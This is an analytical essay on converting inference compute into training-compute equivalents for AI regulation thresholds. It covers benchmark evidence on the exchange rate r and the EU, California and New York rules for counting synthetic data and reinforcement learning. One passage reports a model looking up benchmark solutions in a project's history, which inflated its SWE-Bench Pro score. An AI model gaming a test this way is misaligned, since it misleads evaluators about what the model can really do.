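Ruiloba Portilla combined Artificial Analysis's scores and token counts with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main comparisons use four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

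For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands by output tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each. He repeated this separately for models grouped by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide between 10²² and 10²⁷ FLOP. Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. At a given number of tokens, models with more training compute generally scored higher.

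The exchange rate comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training, so r would be about 0.7. He considers this consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb that saving 1 OOM of training takes 1 to 2 OOM of inference.

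### What the token counts imply

The two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 OOM, whereas 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25. The appendix takes the 1.4 from the same two points on the curves, so the figure looks like an arithmetic slip, perhaps from reading 14.4 as 1.44 times ten. With the stated counts, r is 0.86.

This rate is based on token counts, though, and smaller models use less compute per token. If both groups of models were compute-optimal, the larger ones would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller models would then use only 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.66 OOM, and r would be about 1.5.

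Few developers still follow the compute-optimal split, so the correction is probably smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as its gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion). If the models in the GPQA comparison differed in the same way, r would be about 1.

| Calculation | Inference for 1 OOM of training | r |
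|---|---|---|
| Published result | 1.4 OOM | 0.71 |
| Published token counts | 1.16 OOM | 0.86 |
| Token counts, converted to FLOP with gpt-oss sizes | 1.0 OOM | 1.0 |
| Token counts, converted to FLOP with compute-optimal sizes | 0.66 OOM | 1.5 |

The rate in tokens is appropriate when i_0 is set separately for each model, and the converted rates are appropriate when one i_0, in FLOP, covers all models. At 0.66 orders of magnitude, the result would fall outside Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

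The width of the training bands adds more uncertainty than the slip. Two bands labelled 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ can contain models whose training compute differs by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. With 1.16 OOM of inference, r in tokens could therefore be between 0.43 and 1.3. The averages probably lie well inside that range, but the labels alone don't show where.

The comparison may well also be between large models without reasoning training and small models with it. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the token totals cover one pass through the test, the larger models wrote about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. The first figure suggests a short worked answer and the second a reasoning model. Comparing such models is different from giving one model more inference, and a model without reasoning training might gain much less from writing fourteen times as many tokens.

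Release dates may bias the result too. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens. If the smaller models that reached 70% were newer than the larger ones, part of the saving came from better training methods and r is too high. Averaging the ten best results also favours bands that contain many models, since the best ten of fifty will usually score higher than the best ten of twelve.

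The long-document test gives a second estimate of r. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1 OOM more tokens than models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts r near 1 when measured in tokens. But the count includes only the tokens the models wrote, and much of the work in such a test is reading.

### Two models from the same developer

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and both have settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how long a model works before it answers. Ruiloba Portilla compared both models' scores at low and high effort, which gives four results per benchmark.

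On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent, the smaller model gained more.

The exchange rate r is the gain from inference divided by the gain from training, so a fivefold difference in these slopes does not mean a fivefold difference in r. A small model that scores near zero may gain little from either. Ruiloba Portilla's appendix explains how to calculate both gains from the four scores, but he presents only the ratio of the inference gains.

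Some invented scores show how the calculation would work. Suppose that high effort uses ten times as many tokens as low effort:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 12% |
| Larger model, 0.95 OOM more training | 20% | 30% |

The larger model gains five times as much from high effort as the smaller one. For the smaller model, high effort closes a fifth of the low-effort gap between the two models, so it replaces about 0.2 OOM of training, and r is about 0.2. The larger model gains 10 points from high effort, while its extra training is worth 18 points at high effort, so its r is about 0.5. Both rates come from the same four scores, so a statute with a single constant would be wrong about at least one of the models.

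Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model usually gains more per token on harder benchmarks. This conflicts with his later statement that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. If the larger model gains more per token, giving both models extra tokens widens its lead and makes it harder for the smaller model to catch up. Training and inference then complement each other. His results fit better with the opposite conclusion, that inference replaces training best on easier tasks, as Snell and colleagues also found on mathematics questions. This would strengthen his case for training thresholds, because small models would struggle most with the tasks that worry regulators.

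### Tasks with and without feedback

The gain from inference compute depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half of the runs, they were told whether an answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, given a partial score).

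The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level that other evaluators typically use. The last two columns give the gain per order of magnitude (OOM) of budget increase, because the increases differ greatly in size.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Gain per OOM with feedback | Gain per OOM without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
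| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.9 points | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer terminal tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

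For each order of magnitude increase in budget, TerminalBench gains almost as much as FrontierMath and fifty times as much as HealthBench. Its total gain seems small because its budget increased only a little.

Feedback nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, but made almost no difference on FrontierMath, where they could run code, possibly because models that can test their own work depend less on outside feedback. The figures without feedback also somewhat overstate performance, because they count a problem as solved if any submission was correct, and a real user would not know which one to choose. Scores fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted.

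These gains come from inference alone. The rate r could still be the same on every benchmark if more training helped just as little on the benchmarks where more inference helped little. On HealthBench, that would mean the models gain almost nothing from more training, which seems unlikely.

*SWE-Test* (2026) provides a smaller comparison with a single model, GLM-5.1, which had to find software vulnerabilities. It made 60 attempts at each setting:

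| Reasoning effort | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

High effort helped in both cases, but low effort with feedback did better than high effort without it. At medium effort, successes fell from four to two, which could easily be chance.

Theory also gives reasons to expect the rate to vary between tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a scoring model selects the best of many answers. In that case, adding compute to inference helps more than adding it to training if the scoring model is accurate and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) also reports differences between tasks, based on experiments. Running several copies of a small model could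 be a good use of a fixed amount of compute on reasoning tasks, but larger models did better on tasks that required broad knowledge.

Even the effect of difficulty depends on how one measures it. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), researchers sorted 1,000 questions by how often a model solved them in 20 attempts, and then gave the model 15 to 20 times as much compute:

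| Questions | Original accuracy | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 2.2 points | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 8.5 points | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 9.0 points | 10% |

In points, hard questions benefited most. As a share of the errors that remained, they benefited least.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical book, describes inference as most useful when a model is competent at a task but hasn't mastered it, because a weaker model mostly repeats its failures and a stronger one has little left to gain. It therefore treats a single exponent for all inference as less stable than separate exponents for each combination of task, checking method and way of using the inference. A law that followed this approach would need a table of rates instead of one constant.

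### When longer reasoning lowers the score

On some tasks, more inference compute lowers accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. In one, the model read that somebody had an apple and an orange, then read irrelevant mathematical statements, and had to say how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed its reasoning budget.

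The results also depended on whether the model or the researchers set the length of its reasoning. When DeepSeek's R1 chose its own length on questions with five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The researchers did not see this pattern when they set its reasoning budget. A model may write more because it is already confused, as may have happened in the longest runs of Bai and colleagues' coding agents.

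Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that would show this decline, so their results are weak evidence of how common it is. They found no decline on standard arithmetic tests. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tested agents on a range of existing benchmarks, found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The comparisons covered four models, all released before the end of 2025.

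More recent models usually gain from higher effort on average, though not at every step. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on four benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at its high setting and 73 at the next setting up, where it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Each model tried each task only once at each setting, and in a separate check with four runs, such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. The drop is therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning hurt performance.

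Losses of this kind needn't make a model less capable, because a user can return to the lower setting. But extra inference is wasted on tasks that a model solves at every setting, because it replaces no training. On such tasks, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

### Differences between model families

Reasoning models differ in whether their longer answers are more accurate. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared shorter and longer answers to the same problems from eight open-weight models. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 22% in its shorter answers and 45% in its longer ones, while DeepSeek's R1 went from 61% in its shorter answers to 48% in its longer ones.

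Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the developers' reinforcement learning algorithms. They did not train models to test this, and the models differ in other ways. Since answer length was left to each model, some long answers may again reflect confusion. If the explanation is right, a developer could change a model's exchange rate by changing the training algorithm, with little effect on training compute.

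The differences persist among newer models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested how well six models worked alongside others. High effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7. On 28 tasks that required an agent to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's success rate fell from 52% to 27%. It wrote 26% more tokens at high effort but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared files where the problem could be found.

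DeepSeek's own results for V4.1-Flash, reported in *Exstill* (2026), are far more favourable to inference. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. That is 23 points per OOM, although the benchmarks differ and the increase in tokens is small.

Effort settings also work differently across models. According to Sun and colleagues, gpt-oss was trained to follow effort instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting its reasoning. Kimi K3's training penalised answers that exceeded a token budget for the problem. "High effort" can therefore mean different amounts of inference in different models, so a regulator would have to compare them at measured token counts.

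Turning reasoning off is not a reliable baseline either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. If the law defined i_0 as an agent's inference with reasoning off, i at low effort could be below i_0.

High effort can even change what a benchmark measures. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contained the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its extra-high setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the extra-high setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An exchange rate based on the original version would have counted successes as inference replacing training, even though some came from looking up the solution.

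### How reasoning training changes the rate

Training a model to reason can greatly improve its results with little additional compute. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 at high effort. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's main training run, which would increase total training compute by less than 0.05 orders of magnitude.

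In this comparison, o1 both had additional training and used more inference, but a formula with only C_T and i would have to attribute nearly all of the improvement to inference. The resulting r would be too high for models without reasoning training, while a lower r suited to older models would underestimate o1.

Even if reasoning training were the same everywhere, r might depend on the size of the training run. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically. More training examples reduce the model's errors directly. They also make repeated attempts more productive, until this effect levels off. Before that point, a formula with a constant exponent undervalues training. The result agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that training and sampling interact, but a linear model can't show where the effect would level off for a commercial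 system.

Inference relies on some skills that a model must learn from its training data. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that longer reasoning can harm performance if the training data did not sufficiently cover the skills a task requires. Two models with the same training compute but different data could therefore have rates with opposite signs on the same task.

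### Changes from one half-year to the next

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models by the half-year they appeared. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, but the curves levelled off in every period. Over time, the gain per OOM of tokens declined steadily on AIME and fluctuated on the other benchmarks.

The number of tokens at which models reached their best score generally grew over time, with the long-document test as the main exception. This suggests that the span S, or at least the amount of inference needed to use all of it, has been increasing. The results are rough because each point depends on the single best model in its period. The slopes also exclude results beyond the peak, so they describe only the range in which more tokens helped.

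None of this shows directly whether r has changed. That would require comparing models with the same training compute in each period. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are too sparse for this comparison and calls his exchange rate a snapshot.

The change is clearer for agents. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, researchers from AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models unusually large budgets for hacking tasks. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed, while older models gained less. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At that limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average.

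An increase of 10 to 50 times is 1 to 1.7 OOM. If each OOM replaced 0.7 OOM of training compute, the span would grow by 0.7 to 1.2 OOM. A legislator who had set S at 2 based on the older models would then have needed to set it at roughly 3. AISI cautions that the result may not hold outside hacking tasks, and mentions evidence from METR, another evaluation organisation, that results differ on some software tasks.

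Later work covered more kinds of task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, in both hacking and software engineering. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

AISI estimated that the best models complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in this task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The newest models therefore gained more from the additional inference than their predecessors, although AISI notes that they did worse on 10–30% of individual tasks.

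These findings may be compatible with Ruiloba Portilla's flat slopes. Most of his data come from questions with one final answer, while AISI's agents could try something, see the result and correct their mistakes. If that explains the difference, r could be steady for examination questions while rising for agents.

Models of a given training compute are also getting smaller. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that their number of parameters, relative to the compute-optimal number, falls by 42% each year. After two years, a model with the same training compute would use about a third as much compute per token. If i_0 were a fixed number of FLOP, a reply of the same length would count as about half an OOM less inference. At r = 0.7, the newer model would have half the effective compute of the older one, even though it would probably be better.

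### Undisclosed training compute

For most closed models, the training compute in these comparisons is an outside estimate, and a modest error in it has a large effect on r. Suppose two models appear to differ by 1 OOM of training compute, and the smaller one matches the larger with 1.16 OOM more tokens. If one estimate is wrong by up to a factor of three, the real difference is between about 0.5 and 1.5 OOM, and r is between 0.45 and 1.3. If both estimates are wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the real difference could be close to zero or almost 2 OOM.

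Averaging over many models reduces independent errors but doesn't remove shared ones, such as a wrong assumption about how much compute companies spend on reasoning training. Developers of closed models usually don't publish the number of active parameters, so outsiders can't reliably convert tokens to FLOP. Epoch AI isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

A regulator could require developers to report these figures, but the models would still be hard to compare. A company might have only one or two models trained with similar methods at different scales, and models from different companies differ in data, algorithms and reasoning training as well as compute.

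### How much the rate affects the legal result

The table shows what happens to Model A, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, if it uses 1,000 times the reference amount of inference. The table leaves out the cap so that only r varies. The last column gives how much inference Model A would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, the level of the California and New York thresholds.

| r | Effective compute at 1,000 × i_0 | Above 10²⁶? | Inference needed to reach 10²⁶ |
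|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | no | 10,000 × i_0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | yes | 720 × i_0 |
| 0.86 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | yes | 210 × i_0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | yes | 100 × i_0 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | yes | 22 × i_0 |

All five rates appear in the evidence, and their results differ by a factor of 1,000. Model A needs 2 OOM of additional effective compute and has 3 OOM of additional inference, so its legal status changes at r = 2/3, just below 0.7, the rate closest to Ruiloba Portilla's published result.

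A cap narrows the range but makes the result depend on S. With S = 2, Model A is again capped at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP for every rate above 2/3. With S = 2.1, the two state laws would cover it at r = 0.7.

For a single constant to work, r would have to stay within a narrow range. Erben and colleagues accept that honest estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, so a similar tolerance seems reasonable for the inference adjustment. At 1,000 times the reference amount, an error of 0.1 in r changes effective compute by a factor of two. A legal value of 0.7 would therefore be accurate enough only if the true rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 for all tasks relevant to the law, and for every developer's models, until the law was next revised. At 10,000 times the reference amount, the tolerance shrinks to 0.075. The span would need to be similarly stable for any model that reached the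 cap.

Most of the positive rates from controlled experiments lie between 0.5 and 1, so a legal value of 0.75 could be off by as much as 0.25 within that range. An error that large keeps the result within a factor of two only up to about 16 times the reference amount of 10¹⁴ FLOP. Model A already uses 55 times that amount when it writes a reasoning reply of 30,000 tokens.

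## Inference that existing rules already count as training

Most of the inference discussed so far happens when somebody uses a finished model. Developers also run models to produce training material, and some existing rules count that compute as training compute. These rules give a FLOP used to generate text the same weight as a FLOP used to adjust parameters, so no conversion factor is necessary.

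Developers train on model outputs in two ways. A model can generate *synthetic data*, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, which the developer then uses to train the same model or another one. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts each problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

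### How generation can outweigh training

Suppose that a model with N parameters generates text, and that the developer keeps a fraction f of the tokens and trains the same model on them once. Each generated token takes 2N operations, and the developer has to generate 1/f tokens for every one it keeps. Training on the kept token takes another 6N. The cost per kept token is therefore

2N / f + 6N

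and generation accounts for 1 / (1 + 3f) of it.

| Fraction kept (f) | Generation | Training | Total | Share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2N | 6N | 8N | 25% |
| 1/3 | 6N | 6N | 12N | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20N | 6N | 26N | 77% |
| 0.01 | 200N | 6N | 206N | 97% |

If a larger model generates the data, its parameter count replaces N in the generation term. When that model is ten times the size of the one being trained, generation's share of compute reaches 97% at f = 0.1. In reinforcement learning, f can be close to 1, because many algorithms also learn from failed attempts.

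Erben and colleagues, external experts writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give two very different examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go through the kind of self-play and tree search that Jones used for Hex. Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it about 10¹¹, so generation made up 99.8% of the total. Tülu 405B is a language model that the research group AllenAI trained on pairs of better and worse answers. A fixed copy of the model had to process every pair, which added 2N operations per token to the usual 6N. The whole stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding writing and grading the answers, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model.

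Public figures for reasoning models are scarce. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for training after the main run. If all of that went to reinforcement learning, generation would be 5% of R1's total at f = 1 and 15% at f = 0.1. Neither share would matter much for a threshold set at a power of ten, although both would grow if developers used a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

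Whether the law applies to Model A could depend on whether generation counts. Suppose its developer improves it with synthetic data at f = 0.1. If generation counts, each kept token adds about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP, and Model A reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 3.8 trillion kept tokens. If only the training step counts, it reaches the threshold after about 16 trillion.

### What the European Commission counts

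Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning as an activity whose computation counts. Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the details. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

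If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the provider has to count the forward calculations that produced it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the developer needed them to find those 10. This is the 2N / f term at f = 0.1.

Providers may leave out the compute for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data
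- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them, including failed attempts at synthetic data
- training the parent model in *distillation*, where one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the *reward models* that score attempts in reinforcement learning

There is little difference between a discarded sample and a discarded experiment. A developer who keeps 10 samples out of 100 counts the compute used to generate all 100, but one who rejects the whole batch, changes the instructions and starts again can probably leave the first batch out.

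Because public data is exempt, a developer could also publish a synthetic dataset to remove the compute used to generate it from the legal total. At f = 0.1, generation is 77% of the compute in that stage. Competitors would get the data, so few developers would publish valuable data for this reason alone. It is unclear whether publishing only the kept samples would also exempt the compute used to generate the discarded ones.

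The Commission doesn't mention the trial answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning, but they almost certainly count. The parameter updates depend on them, and they are model-written training text that the developer normally keeps private. The Commission evidently had reinforcement learning in mind, because it exempted the training of reward models, but it didn't exempt trial answers.

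Compute used to generate synthetic data seems to count towards only one of the two EU figures. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission uses cumulative compute, which includes synthetic data generation. For 10²³, its rough guide for identifying general-purpose models, it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. On the natural reading, this excludes compute used beforehand to generate a dataset with another model. The same model can therefore have two different training compute totals under the same guidelines.

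Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. The usual formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens doesn't meet that standard when generating data takes a large share of the compute, since at f = 0.1 it counts only 6N of the 26N operations. The developer could count the rest from chip records if it generated the data on its own hardware. If it bought the answers from another company's closed model, it would have neither the chip records nor the number of parameters.

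The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission has said that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, but there is no good evidence that it has revised the text so far. Its website still presented the guidelines as a 2025 document in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July, but describes the same 10²³ test. The firm has probably misdated the 2025 document.

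### The case against counting synthetic data

The Commission consulted companies and experts before it settled on these rules. The final guidelines have more detailed instructions on synthetic data than the consultation draft, according to a comparison of the two by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025).

An unsigned industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, had asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argues that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix, because developers seldom use a whole synthetic dataset, and that they can't isolate the compute behind the portions they do use.

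The Commission's 100-sample example is a good answer to the first argument, since finding good samples requires generating the discarded ones too. The second argument is stronger for old datasets, which several teams may have filtered and mixed without keeping records. For new data, a developer needs only the number of generated tokens and the size of the model that generated them to estimate the compute, and the 30% margin leaves some room for error.

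Erben and colleagues take a more careful approach and would count an operation as training if it directly updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play and reinforcement learning meet the second condition because the model's attempts reflect its current abilities and lose much of their value for training a different model. Generating a general synthetic dataset doesn't meet it, because a developer can store the data, sell it or train other models on it. Erben and colleagues therefore regard this as closer to creating a dataset than to training.

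They also have practical objections:

- Auditors can't reliably tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them.
- Two companies may train on equally good data after one generated 10 answers per question and the other 100, so the legal totals differ while the models may not.
- A company that generates data itself should not face a higher count than one that buys similar data.
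- Some datasets have many sources. Ultrafeedback, a collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, and the developers of many of them have not disclosed their compute.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 supports the opposite view. Their report does not represent the Commission's position, although they belonged to an expert group that advised it.

The experts' objection about rejected answers is a real problem for compute as a measure of capability, but leaving generation out would let a developer at f = 0.01 do 97% of the work in a stage without adding anything to the legal total. The test of reusability is also hard to apply to a developer who repeatedly generates answers with the latest version of a model, saves the best ones and trains on them. Other models could use the saved answers as a dataset, yet the answers also depend on the model's current state, and the whole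 process is very close to reinforcement learning. The experts' second condition would probably cover each round, so a developer who wanted to avoid the count would have to generate the answers with an older version or a separate model. The Commission's rule is harder to avoid in this way because it applies to any private synthetic data, whichever model generated it.

Erben and colleagues would exempt operations from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of total training compute. On the estimate for R1, the exemption would cover all the generation in its reinforcement learning, whatever the value of f. Such an exemption may answer the industry's complaint better than removing synthetic data from the count, because developers would still have to count large operations but would not have to track small ones in detail.

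### Reinforcement learning and distillation in California and New York

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a much shorter definition, which counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original training run. Reinforcement learning requires generating trial answers, so a developer would struggle to argue that the compute used to generate them isn't part of it.

The wording doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. A developer could argue that generating a synthetic dataset comes before the original training run, just as collecting web pages does. A developer using distillation clearly has to count the training of the smaller "student" model, but it is uncertain whether the compute used to generate the larger "teacher" model's answers counts. Nothing in the wording suggests that the developer must add the teacher's own training compute.

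Counting the compute used to generate training data can more than double a model's total. Suppose a compute-optimal teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP generates one trillion tokens for Model A, and the developer keeps them all. Generating the tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Model A on them takes about 5.5 × 10²³. Including its original training, Model A's total is about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if generating the tokens counts and 1.5 × 10²⁴ if it doesn't. If the teacher's training also counted, almost any student would exceed the state thresholds.

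The state laws are broader than the EU's on one point, because they also count integer operations. Developers sometimes run models with parameters rounded to integers to save memory and time. The Commission tells providers to count all levels of floating-point precision equally, but this doesn't settle whether integer operations count. On a literal reading, the EU total would exclude generation with integer arithmetic.

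| Operations | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answers in reinforcement learning | almost certainly count | count | probably count |
| Private synthetic data, with discarded samples | counts | doesn't count if other models could use it | not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | doesn't count | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Teacher's answers in distillation | count if private | count only if tied to the student's training | not mentioned |
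| Training the teacher | doesn't count | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | doesn't count | usually doesn't count | not mentioned |

### The same operations at different weights

A combined formula would weight identical operations very differently depending on why someone ran the model. For example, a 30,000-token reasoning answer from Model A uses about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Generating it during reinforcement learning adds that amount to the EU total, while generating it during a safety evaluation adds nothing. An answer generated for a customer does not count under current law, but the multiplicative formula, with i_0 = 10¹⁴ FLOP and r = 0.7, raises Model A's effective compute from 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵.

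The formula discounts inference after release when compute is measured in orders of magnitude, although one extra FLOP per task can still count for billions of FLOP of training. It does not count the volume of ordinary use. Model A's customers receive about 37 trillion tokens a year in replies of ordinary length, and these do not change its effective compute. But Model A would reach the EU threshold if its developer generated 38 trillion tokens for training and kept a tenth of them.

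The different treatment has some justification, because training changes the model for every later user, while the inference spent on one answer improves only that answer. But a developer can often replace inference with training. Suppose Model A makes 100 attempts at each problem, which gives it an effective compute of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, trains on the best 1%, and gets a model that does as well with a single attempt. Training compute rises to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the adjustment for inference is now zero because the model uses ordinary inference. Effective compute has fallen by a factor of almost nine, although the model is just as capable and needs less compute per answer. Training might not preserve the whole gain in practice, but even a partial success would reward the developer for doing the search during development instead of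 each time the model is used.

The release date doesn't cleanly separate training compute from inference compute either. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, but the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of one lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep monitoring its compute after release. A reinforcement learning run on a model that is already on the market therefore adds to the same total. Inference counts toward that total if the developer uses the output to train the model, whether before or after release.

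### Counting the same work twice

A developer can also decide to train on a model's outputs after generating them. Many companies keep conversations with customers, and some may train on the answers their models wrote. When Model A answers a customer, the operations are inference. If the answer later enters the training data, it looks like private synthetic data, and the operations that produced it may then count as training compute.

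This matters most for a formula that adds deployment compute to training compute. In a year, Model A uses 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to answer its customers. Suppose that the developer then trains it on a tenth of those answers, which takes another 2 × 10²⁴:

| Treatment of the customers' answers | Training and deployment compute |
|---|---|
| Counted once, as deployment | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kept tenth also counted as synthetic data | 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
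| All answers also counted as synthetic data | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Counting even the kept tenth twice would take Model A over 10²⁵. The Commission probably would not treat the other nine tenths as discarded samples, because the developer generated them to serve customers, and recital 111 covers activities intended to enhance the model. A combined rule could avoid double counting by assigning each operation to one term according to its purpose at the time. But a company could then claim that it generated training data to serve customers, so the regulator would need a way to check the purpose.

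Double counting can also occur within training compute. If a developer trains two variants of a model from a shared base and merges them, adding the full training compute of each variant counts the base twice. With a base of 10²⁴ FLOP and 10²³ FLOP of further training for each variant, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁴ instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once. The Commission asks providers to include the compute behind the combined parameters but gives no rule for a shared base.

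The multiplicative formula is less prone to this kind of error because it uses the inference compute for one task instead of a running total, but it can still count the same improvement twice. If the developer of Model A trains it on the best of many attempts and users then make 100 attempts per problem with the new version, the formula multiplies the higher training compute by 25, giving 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new version has already learned much of what users previously needed repeated attempts to find, so 100 attempts probably improve its results less than they improved the old version's. Rules for assigning operations to the training or inference term can't fix this, because the operations are different and only their benefits overlap.

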